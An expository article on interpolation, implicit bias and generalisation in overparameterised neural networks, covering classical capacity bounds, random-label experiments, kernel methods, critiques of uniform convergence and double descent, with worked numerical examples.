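# Why overparameterised neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still generalise: interpolation and implicit bias

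## Training error, test error and the classical warning against a perfect fit

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. The goal is generalisation, which means getting right answers on new examples. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to match the training examples exactly. They often do match them exactly (interpolation), even when some of the supplied answers are wrong, and still predict new cases well. Statistics textbooks warn that an exact match should lead to poor predictions on new examples, and many researchers now use theory and experiments to try to explain why it often doesn't.

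### A picture classifier and its errors

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It has ten classes, six animals and four vehicles, so a simple task is to tell animals from vehicles. Researchers usually train a classifier on 50,000 of the pictures, the training set, and keep the other 10,000 as the test set. Training error is the share of the training set that the classifier gets wrong. Test error is the share of the test set it gets wrong, and it estimates the error on all pictures from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

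The number of mistakes is a poor guide for adjusting weights, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the count. Training therefore uses a loss, which is a smoother measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. If a network outputs 0.8 for a frog whose label is 1, the squared loss is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. It starts from random weights and computes a slope for each one, which is how fast the average loss would rise if that weight increased. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slope for some weight is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the weight drops by 0.2. It then computes new slopes and repeats, often many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the slopes from one randomly chosen picture, or a small batch, instead of all 50,000, so each step is noisier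 but takes far less computation.

Some error on new pictures is unavoidable. At 32 by 32 pixels, a dark speck against the sky may be a bird or an aeroplane. Suppose that 90% of pictures looking exactly like this one are labelled "animal". The best classifier predicts "animal" and is wrong on 10% of these pictures. Averaging this unavoidable error over all pictures gives the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier could reach. A classifier's excess risk is its expected test error minus the Bayes risk. Label noise is the variation in labels that the pictures do not determine, together with labels that are wrong.

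In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and showed each flagged picture to five people. They found that 54 of the 275 flagged CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, or 0.54% of the test set. In ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they found 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000, close to 6%. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the unflagged pictures. If CIFAR-10's training labels are about as clean, a network that fits all 50,000 has fitted a few hundred wrong ones. That is only a mild test of the textbook warning, which is why many experiments add wrong labels on purpose.

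Ambiguity is harder to measure than outright error. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each test picture the averaged answers of 47 to 63 people. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that the Bayes risk estimated from these answers is higher than the error an existing image classifier already achieves, which is impossible for a true minimum. The people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken pictures, whereas the original labels came from searching the internet by class name, before any shrinking. So the noise level depends on the whole labelling procedure, not only on the pictures.

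### Why a low training error can mislead

If a million classifiers each label 20 pictures by tossing a coin, on average about one will get all 20 right. That classifier has zero training error but a true error of 50%. For any single classifier picked in advance, the training error on a large sample is a reliable estimate of the true error, by the law of large numbers. When the classifier is picked after looking at the data, the training error tends to be too low, because the search selects for classifiers that match the sample by chance.

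More data fixes this if the class of candidates is limited. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard bound for a finite class. If a candidate makes no training mistakes, its true error is at most the sum of the logarithm of the number of candidates and a term for the desired confidence, divided by the number of examples. For a million candidates and 95% confidence, 20 pictures give a limit of 84%, which is too high to be useful, while 10,000 pictures give a limit of 0.17%. Someone guessing by coin toss has essentially no chance of labelling all 10,000 pictures correctly, even with a million attempts.

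The general version of this idea is uniform convergence. A class of classifiers has this property if, with high probability, training error and true error are close for every classifier in the class at once when the sample is large enough. The two errors are then close for whichever classifier the training algorithm picks, however it picks it.

A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so counting candidates no longer works. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis counted labellings instead. Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of pictures for which the class can produce every possible assignment of the two labels. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points and never for four, so their VC dimension is three. For a class with VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, the gap between training and true error is, up to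 constants and logarithms, at most about

$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

A linear classifier that takes the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture as input has a VC dimension of 3,073. With 50,000 training pictures, the formula gives about 0.25, which is a loose but meaningful bound. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) recount in *Deep learning* that the VC dimension of neural networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, the formula would give roughly 4.5. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing.

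The number of weights is only a rough proxy for capacity. Zhao gives the textbook counterexample, classifiers that take the sign of a sine wave whose frequency is the only parameter. This family has infinite VC dimension because a high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

The VC dimension is also a worst-case measure, taken over all possible sets of pictures. Rademacher complexity uses typical pictures. To compute it, we attach a random +1 or −1 to each picture in a sample, find the classifier in the class that best matches those signs, and average the strength of the match over many draws. A class that can match any signs has the maximum complexity of 1. Bartlett and colleagues set out a theorem showing that the expected worst gap between training and test error in the class lies between about half and about twice this quantity. No other measure could therefore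 bound that gap much more tightly for the class as a whole.

This refinement does not give a useful bound for large networks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that any uniform convergence bound covering everything an overparameterised model can represent is vacuous, because the model can match random signs on the whole training set. Trained networks also fit random labels in practice.

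### Trading fit for simplicity

For rich classes, a second option in classical theory is to arrange the candidates in nested classes of increasing capacity and choose the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. This rule favours a more complicated classifier only if it reduces training error by more than the added penalty. Practical methods for limiting overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, follow the same reasoning.

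Both options assume that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow. Very small models underfit, since they cannot tell a frog from a truck however long they train. Larger ones start to fit accidents of the sample, which raises their test error. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The warning applies from the interpolation threshold, the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. Belkin and colleagues put this threshold at roughly one weight per training example for each output. By that rule, a network with one output for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes reaches it at around 500,000 weights.

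The usual explanation of the U-shaped test error curve splits the expected squared error into squared bias, variance and the variance of the label noise. Bias is the difference between the truth and the model's average prediction across many fresh training samples, and variance is the spread of its predictions around that average. Bigger models should have less bias and more variance, so test error should be lowest at some intermediate size.

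This trade-off does not always hold. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, examines a simple method that predicts by averaging the labels of the *k* most similar training examples. With *k* = 1 it interpolates, because every training picture is its own nearest neighbour. If the method is tested on the same pictures with freshly drawn labels, bias is zero at *k* = 1 and tends to grow with *k*, while variance shrinks, which gives the textbook U-shaped error curve. The argument fails on new pictures, because no training picture matches a new one exactly and even *k* = 1 has bias. In Curth's simulation, with 100 training examples and five input features, raising *k* from 1 towards 10 lowered both bias and variance, so a method that is not a neural network showed no trade-off in that range.

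The warning against a perfect fit is strictly correct when a model is re-tested on the same inputs with fresh labels. An interpolating model reproduces the noise in each training label, and the fresh label has noise of its own, so the expected squared error is exactly twice the noise variance, whatever the model's size. This result does not extend to new inputs.

Label noise also limits what the classical bounds can prove. Suppose 5% of the labels in both the training and test sets are wrong at random. A classifier that fits every training label has zero training error, but even the best classifier disagrees with 5% of the test labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the perfectly fitted classifier has a generalisation gap of at least five percentage points, however many pictures it trains on, so no valid bound on the gap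 can be lower.

Bartlett and colleagues show that the standard tools also fail to give a useful bound on the excess risk, even though it could still be zero. The bounds from these tools assume nothing about how the inputs are distributed, so they must also hold when the model is re-tested on the same inputs with new labels, where the excess risk of a perfect fit equals the noise. Any explanation of how a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well must therefore use something about the distribution of the inputs.

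None of this contradicts the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, limited capacity is the condition for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution. A model without that guarantee may still predict well on the data it is used on.

### Many perfect fits, and the shortest one

Once a model is overparameterised, "the" perfect fit no longer exists. Describe each picture by three numbers: whether it is mostly green, whether it has straight edges, and whether the object sits in the centre. A linear model multiplies them by weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and adds up the results, and a positive total means "animal". The training set has two pictures, a centred green frog (1, 0, 1) with label +1 and a centred truck with straight edges (0, 1, 1) with label −1. An exact fit requires

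$$w_1 + w_3 = 1, \qquad w_2 + w_3 = -1.$$

The two equations have three unknowns, so the third weight can take any value $t$ if the first two are $1-t$ and $-1-t$. Choosing $t = 0$ gives the weights (1, −1, 0), and $t = 3$ gives (−2, −4, 3). Both have zero training error. For a green picture with no straight edges and the object off to one side, (1, 0, 0), the first model outputs +1, an animal, and the second outputs −2, a vehicle. The training data don't determine which is right, so the prediction depends on whatever led training to one set of weights rather than another.

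The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the shortest weight vector, where length usually means the square root of the sum of squared weights. Here it is (1, −1, 0), with length about 1.4, compared with 5.4 for the other. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss, started from zero, ends at this solution. The shorter vector also gives the sensible answer about the green picture, partly because of how the three features are set up. Zhao warns against treating a preference for shorter vectors as a guarantee of good predictions.

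Adding a penalty can also lead to the same solution. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights. With $\lambda = 1$ in the example, the weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0), and the model misses both labels by a half. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are about (0.99, −0.99, 0). As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator.

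At any positive $\lambda$, the penalty is explicit regularisation, meaning that someone added it deliberately. In this example, it makes the weights smaller but the fit worse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures, are also explicit. Gradient descent without a penalty doesn't worsen the fit, and its preference only decides between solutions that fit equally well. That preference, whether it comes from the algorithm or the architecture, is implicit bias. Some authors, including Bartlett and colleagues, call it implicit regularisation, which makes it easy to confuse with explicit regularisation.

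Interpolation is also different from memorisation. A network that interpolates CIFAR-10 reproduces the label of every training picture, but it would probably have labelled an ordinary picture of a frog correctly without training on it, because the training set contains many other frogs. The network has memorised a picture only if it reproduces the label because that picture was in the training set, as with a frog labelled "truck".

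### Kernels and very wide networks

Much of the theory of interpolation concerns kernel regression, which is easier to analyse than a neural network. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are. To predict the label of a new picture, kernel regression adds up its similarities to all the training pictures, each multiplied by a coefficient. Fitting 50,000 labels exactly means solving 50,000 linear equations for 50,000 coefficients. This is equivalent to fitting a linear model with a huge, possibly infinite, number of features, and the solution is that model's minimum-norm interpolator.

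Very wide neural networks can behave in the same way. Under a measure called the neural tangent kernel, two pictures are similar if small changes to the weights tend to move the network's outputs on both in the same direction. To calculate it, we list the slopes of the output with respect to every weight for each picture, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the products. At each moment of training with squared loss and very small steps, the kernel determines how the error on one picture changes the prediction on another.

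In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Roughly, with so many weights, each has to move so little that the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting state. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a wide enough network of a common type, trained to the end, makes the same predictions as kernel regression. Zhao explains that such a network reaches a perfect fit because the training loss falls exponentially if the fixed kernel lets training correct every pattern of errors.

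Practical networks mostly do not stay in that regime. Their kernels change a lot during training as the networks develop new features, and according to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), the best networks consistently beat their fixed-kernel counterparts by substantial margins. A theorem about kernels therefore gives firm evidence about very wide networks whose weights barely move, but only suggestive evidence about the networks people use.

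## Networks that can fit random labels

A network with a million weights might still behave like a simple model if training reached only a small part of what those weights can express. One way to check is to train the network on images with random labels, which a simple model would fail to fit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran this test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, and much of the later research on interpolation responds to their results.

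### The randomisation test

Zhang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a label drawn at random from the ten classes. Each picture kept its label throughout training, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They trained the same networks, with the same settings, on the true labels and on the random ones. In other versions, they randomised only some of the labels, shuffled the pixels in the same way for every picture or differently for each one, or replaced the pictures with random noise.

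They used four networks. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, well-known image classifiers whose convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The other two were plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All four have well over 500,000 weights, the rough interpolation threshold for CIFAR-10. Without explicit regularisation, all four reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The other results were:

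| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The last column is as expected, since there was nothing to learn and guessing gives 10%. But the networks fitted the random labels surprisingly easily. Training took only a few times longer than on the true labels, with no retuning. The loss barely moved at first and then fell quickly. The networks also fitted random pixels and pure noise, and started to do so sooner than with random labels on real pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than real pictures of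 the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

With only some of the labels randomised, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased. So at intermediate levels of randomisation, the networks learned from the remaining true labels while memorising the wrong ones.

ImageNet is a harder test, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network, again without retuning, fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It scored 0.11% on the test set, where random guessing would score 0.1%.

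### What the test rules out

On the true labels, the small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points. On the random labels, its gap was about 90 points. This is a problem for any theory that explains the small gap with a bound that holds for all data:

1. The bound must hold for the random labels too, so there it must be at least 90 points.
2. The two training runs differ only in their labels. The pictures, the network and the algorithm are the same.
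3. If the bound does not depend on the labels, it has the same value in both runs.
4. So it is also at least 90 points for the true labels, which is no better than what guessing would guarantee.

The VC dimension fails this test because it depends only on the class of classifiers. Rademacher complexity fails because it measures how well the class can match random signs, which is nearly the same as fitting random labels, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum.

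Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than the class. It measures how much the loss on any example can change when we replace one training example, in the worst case over all training sets. If this change is always tiny, the generalisation gap must be small. But the worst case includes training sets with random labels, so this measure is also the same for both runs. Weaker versions of stability take the data into account, so they can differ between the runs. The worst case can also be unrepresentative. In experiments on simple two-dimensional data, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) finds that the point where the loss is least stable usually lies far from any real data.

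The random-label result counts against one possible defence of the classical theory, which is that the algorithm has low effective capacity because it can only reach a small part of a large class. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low effective capacity would have kept the gap between training and test error small on the random labels as well, so the networks would have had a high training error there, but their training error was low. Training on real data may still lead to only a small set of classifiers, which is a narrower claim.

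Bounds that depend on the trained weights or on the labels can also survive. Many of them use the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that the gap is at most, up to constants and logarithms, about

$$\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt{n}},$$

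plus a small term for confidence. Here $B$ is the typical length of an input, $\gamma$ is the chosen margin and $n$ is the number of training examples. (Examples with a margin below $\gamma$ count as training errors.) The quantity $R$ is mainly the product, over all layers, of the most that each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. A network that has to give different labels to two similar frogs must stretch the small difference between them a lot, so random labels should lead to a larger $R$.

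They checked this by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but the margins divided by $R$ were clearly smaller for random labels, as the theory requires. The measure also ranked CIFAR-10 as harder than MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits. It therefore tracks the difference between real and random labels, although a bound can do this and still be far too large to guarantee anything. Bounds based on how far a trained network can be compressed also depend on the labels.

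### What explicit regularisation contributes

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without explicit regularisation to test whether it stops them from using all this capacity on real data. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test set with random cropping of the images and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. The choice of architecture mattered much more. The plain three-layer network fitted the training set as well as Inception did but scored 33 points lower on the test set.

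Regularisation made a bigger difference on ImageNet. Test accuracy fell from 77.84% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay to 59.80% with none of them. Augmentation alone gave 72.95%. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the unregularised score to 63.16%, but early stopping gave no benefit on CIFAR-10.

They also tried to fit random labels with regularisation. With default weight decay, Inception and the three-layer network still fitted 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the one-layer network fitted 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. With data augmentation, Inception also fitted over 99% of random labels after longer training.

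They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". "Not necessary" means that networks without it still predict far better than chance, though an 18-point loss on ImageNet is large. "Not sufficient" applies only to ordinary strengths of regularisation, and not to every network. Without cropping, weight decay prevented AlexNet from fitting random labels, but the network still fitted 100% of the true labels and scored 77.36% on the test set.

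### How few weights a perfect fit needs

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise.

The first step is to choose a direction $a$ and project every input onto it, so that each picture becomes a point on a line. Almost any direction keeps the points distinct. Next, put one threshold $b_j$ just below each point, so that thresholds and points alternate along the line. The network's output is

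$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\ 0).$$

The leftmost point is above only the first threshold, so its label determines $w_1$. The next point is above two thresholds, so its label determines $w_2$, and so on. Suppose three points lie at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels +1, −1 and +1. The first label requires $0.5w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second requires $1.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -8$. The third gives $w_3 = 16$.

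The direction takes $d$ weights, and the thresholds and output weights take $n$ each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 colour values each, the total is 103,072, less than a tenth of the weights in the smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained.

The construction proves only that such weights exist, and gives no reason to expect good predictions. In the example, a new picture at 4 gets an output of 11, although every label is +1 or −1. The experiments show that gradient descent finds perfect fits to random labels, and that the fits it finds on true labels predict well.

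### Kernel machines do the same

Shallow models can also fit noise perfectly and still predict well, so depth isn't the cause of this behaviour. One example is kernel regression, which is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer never changes. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel classifiers on six real datasets and two synthetic ones. The exact fits had optimal or nearly optimal test error on all the real datasets, and stopping training early helped little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where an exact kernel fit to the raw pixels had a test error of 1.2% and adding regularisation did not improve it.

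Belkin, Ma and Mandal also compared two similarity formulas. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak where two inputs coincide, and the Gaussian kernel is smooth there. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones. The Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes for the true labels and 873 for random ones. Yet the two had very similar test errors, even with added label noise. So how easily a method fits random labels doesn't by itself determine how well it generalises.

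Their results with noisy labels also count against margin bounds. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, notes that the randomisation test leaves room for data-dependent bounds when the true labels contain little noise. The kernel experiments add noise on purpose, which leaves much less room for such bounds. If we replace 80% of MNIST labels with random digits, the best possible classifier has an error of about 72%, because a random digit is right a tenth of the time. Guessing has an error of 90%. Kernel classifiers that fit these labels exactly still did much better than chance, so a useful bound would have to fall between 72% and 90%. Belkin, Ma and Mandal knew of no bound precise enough to do that.

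They also proved that, when labels are noisy, the norm of a Gaussian-kernel classifier that fits them with a fixed margin grows almost exponentially with the number of examples. The norm is the length of the weight vector in the equivalent linear model. Most kernel bounds increase with a power of the norm, so they get worse as the number of examples grows. On one synthetic dataset, adding 1% label noise made the norm more than ten times larger, while the test error stayed at the lowest level possible.

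### Uniform convergence over the solutions that training finds

After the randomisation test, many researchers still tried to explain generalisation with uniform convergence by applying it only to classifiers that training is likely to produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that this can fail however small we make that set of classifiers.

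Nagarajan and Kolter first checked how existing bounds on generalisation error change with the size of the training set. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every image. Each doubling of the training set cut the test error by about a quarter but raised two leading bounds, including the one from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, by about 60%. The bounds rose because they increase with the distance the weights move from their starting values, and the weights moved further when there were more data to fit. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

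They then built an example simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has a few coordinates that determine its label and a very large number that contain random noise. A linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights on the noise coordinates are then the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

An output counts as positive if it has the correct sign. On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that noise. The total is about 36. On a new example, the signal again contributes 4, but the noise contributes almost nothing, because the weights contain no copy of it. So the model gets nearly all new examples right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the outputs to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the model gets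 all of them wrong.

The reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original, since the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence allows us to ignore a small share of unlucky samples, but they must be the same samples for every classifier in the class. Here each classifier has its own bad sample, and we can't exclude them all by ignoring only a small share. Even if we keep only classifiers that training produces and that have almost no test error, one of them misclassifies every point in some ordinary sample. The bound is therefore close to 100%, which makes it useless.

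Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network. They trained a wide ReLU network to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong. They conjecture that the decision boundaries of trained networks are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training examples.

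An obvious objection is that the bad sample makes the classifier look worse than it is, whereas the danger in practice is a classifier that looks better than it is. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof covers only two-sided bounds, which limit both overestimates and underestimates of a classifier's error, though they argue that existing methods all in effect produce such bounds. Their results also don't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

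Later work found several ways around the problem:

- Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained model. In linear regression, the stand-in is the minimum-norm fit to the same data with the label noise removed. They bound its generalisation gap, then calculate separately how much the noise adds to the test error.
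- Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only models that fit the actual training set perfectly and have a small norm. This excludes the mismatch above, because a model that gets a whole sample wrong doesn't fit that sample. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, their bound is tight enough to show when a perfect fit to noisy data approaches the lowest possible error.
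- Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, study classifiers that are close to the max-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest training point as far as possible from its boundary. With a strong enough signal, all of these generalise, both in the linear example and in a two-layer network. Classifiers with half the maximum margin can fail completely.

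Glasgow and colleagues also answer the objection about direction. They prove that one-sided bounds fail in the same settings, provided that the bound has to work for a whole family of similar problems rather than one known distribution. I find it hard to avoid

 the conclusion that uniform convergence in its plain form cannot explain these cases, and each of the three repairs adds information about the particular fit that training selects.

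Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. If a class has VC dimension $d$ and the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, no formula that uses only the training set and the trained model can reliably estimate the true error to within about 12 percentage points for every algorithm and distribution. Roughly, the model could have any error on inputs outside the training set, and the training set cannot be used to tell which error it has. Using knowledge of the algorithm helps, but an algorithm that learns some rich families of problems well cannot have a bound that is tight on every distribution. They recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorem covers.

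Some progress has come from bounds that consider only the weight settings the algorithm visits on the actual training set. Leroux and Marcus (2026) review these bounds in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* and report that they can give non-vacuous guarantees. Nagarajan and Kolter's class was larger because it pooled the solutions from nearly all possible training sets.

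### What networks learn from random labels

A network that fits random labels learns something about the pictures, even though it learns nothing about the classes. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different pictures. In some setups it learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to make weights larger, which can itself speed up later training, but the advantage remained when they shrank the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage.

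Part of the explanation lies in the first layer. Small patches of a photograph vary much more in some directions than in others. For instance, neighbouring pixels often get brighter or darker together. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution, training on random labels makes the first-layer weights vary along the same main directions as the data. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the starting weights favour any direction, so any pattern in the trained weights must come from the inputs. Maennel and colleagues saw the same alignment on real photographs. It also appeared with true labels, probably because a tiny patch reveals little about what a picture shows.

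Despite their head start, networks trained first on random labels ended up with lower test accuracy on real labels than networks trained from scratch. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, they also learned more slowly. Maennel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the later layers, which had become so specialised to the random labels that many of their ReLU units output zero on the new pictures.

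## Test error as models grow past the point of perfect fit

The networks in the randomisation test were all well past the interpolation threshold. To see how test error changes on the way there and beyond, we can train increasingly large models on the same data. In many experiments, test error falls, rises to a peak near the threshold, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. The textbook U-shaped curve lacks this second fall. Belkin and colleagues named the full pattern double descent.

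Researchers had seen such peaks before. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) traces the history to observations by Trunk in 1979 and an analysis of linear regression by LeCun and colleagues in 1991. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons few people noticed. The peak is narrow, so experiments with widely spaced model sizes can miss it. Most practitioners also use regularisation or early stopping, either of which hides it.

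### Why the error peaks at the threshold

Suppose two numbers describe each input, and the true label equals the first number. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), so both true labels are 1, but noise has raised the second label to 1.5. An exact linear fit requires

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 1.1\,w_2 = 1.5.$$

The only solution is $w_1 = -4$ and $w_2 = 5$. The weights are large because the inputs differ by only 0.1 while their labels differ by 0.5. For a new input (1, −1), the model predicts −9, but the true value is 1.

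Adding a third number to each input, 1 for the first training input and −1 for the second, allows infinitely many exact fits. The old fit still works with a third weight of zero, so the shortest fit can't be longer than before. The shortest fit is now about (0.59, 0.63, −0.22), with a length of 0.9 instead of 6.4. For the new input (1, −1, 0), it predicts −0.04, with an error of about 1 instead of 10.

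In linear regression, test error peaks when the number of weights is close to the number of training examples, then falls again as weights are added. When the two numbers are equal, the training inputs usually barely vary in some direction, and fitting the noise along that direction takes huge weights. A model with far fewer weights can't fit the noise exactly, and the errors in different labels partly cancel. A model with far more weights can spread the fit over many small ones. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains the second descent this way and proves versions of the result for very large models and datasets.

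### A worked example

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived exact formulas for the simplest case. The inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, and each of the $p$ features is an independent Gaussian number. The model uses the minimum-norm interpolator once it has more features than examples. Let the noise variance be 1 and the true weights have a squared length of 1. The excess risk is then the sum of a variance, caused by label noise, and a squared bias:

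$$\text{variance} = \frac{p}{n-p-1}, \quad \text{bias} = 0 \qquad (p \le n-2),$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{n}{p-n-1}, \quad \text{bias} = 1 - \frac{n}{p} \qquad (p \ge n+2).$$

Between these two ranges, the expected error is infinite. With 100 training examples, the formulas give:

| Features | Variance | Bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 100.02 |
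| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

A model that ignores the input and always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1. Every model in the table does worse than this, some slightly and some by a lot. At 1,000 features, noise adds little error, but the model loses 90% of the signal. The shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly is a combination of the 100 training inputs, so it lies in their span. That span captures, on average, a tenth of the squared length of a weight vector in 1,000 dimensions.

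Here the second descent only takes the model from a terrible fit back towards predicting zero, so a second descent doesn't by itself produce a good predictor. Hastie and colleagues show that when an isotropic model includes every relevant feature, the lowest error always lies below the interpolation threshold, however strong the signal. Zhao describes double descent as mainly an effect of variance and warns against concluding that larger models always generalise better.

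### What the added features must contribute

In the table, the signal strength stays the same and each row spreads it over more features. Extra features help more if they add information that the smaller model lacked. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider labels that depend on 100 features, with 40 training examples and a noise variance of 0.04. The model uses a random subset of the features, and the ones it leaves out act as additional noise. The expected test error is 1.04 with no features. It rises as we add features up to the threshold, then falls to its lowest value, 0.67, when the model uses all 100.

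Large models have an advantage in the first version because each feature is weak and nobody can pick out the good ones in advance. In a second version, the true weights shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the model adds the most important features first. By the same formula, the test error is then lowest at about 14 features, where it is only 0.12.

Features can also help by measuring the same few hidden quantities. Hastie and colleagues analyse a model in which each feature is a noisy mixture of a small number of hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. Each new feature then gives the model another look at them. For natural settings of this model, test error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest when the number of features is far larger than the number of examples. The signal lies in the directions where the inputs vary most, and the minimum-norm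 fit preserves it well there. (Whether the fitted noise is also harmless depends on the remaining directions, which the next section covers.)

Test error past the threshold also depends on the amount of noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) studies a signal made of many waves, observed at a random subset of points and fitted with a random subset of the waves. Without noise, and with 80% of the points observed, the paper's formulas give a lowest error of 0.8 for models below the threshold and 0.2 for models above it, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. But once the noise has more energy than the signal, no model above the threshold has a lower error than one with almost no waves.

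### Random features on real data

Belkin and colleagues tested the idea on real data with random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave with a randomly chosen direction and frequency, applied to the whole image. The model is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, so training is linear regression on the features.

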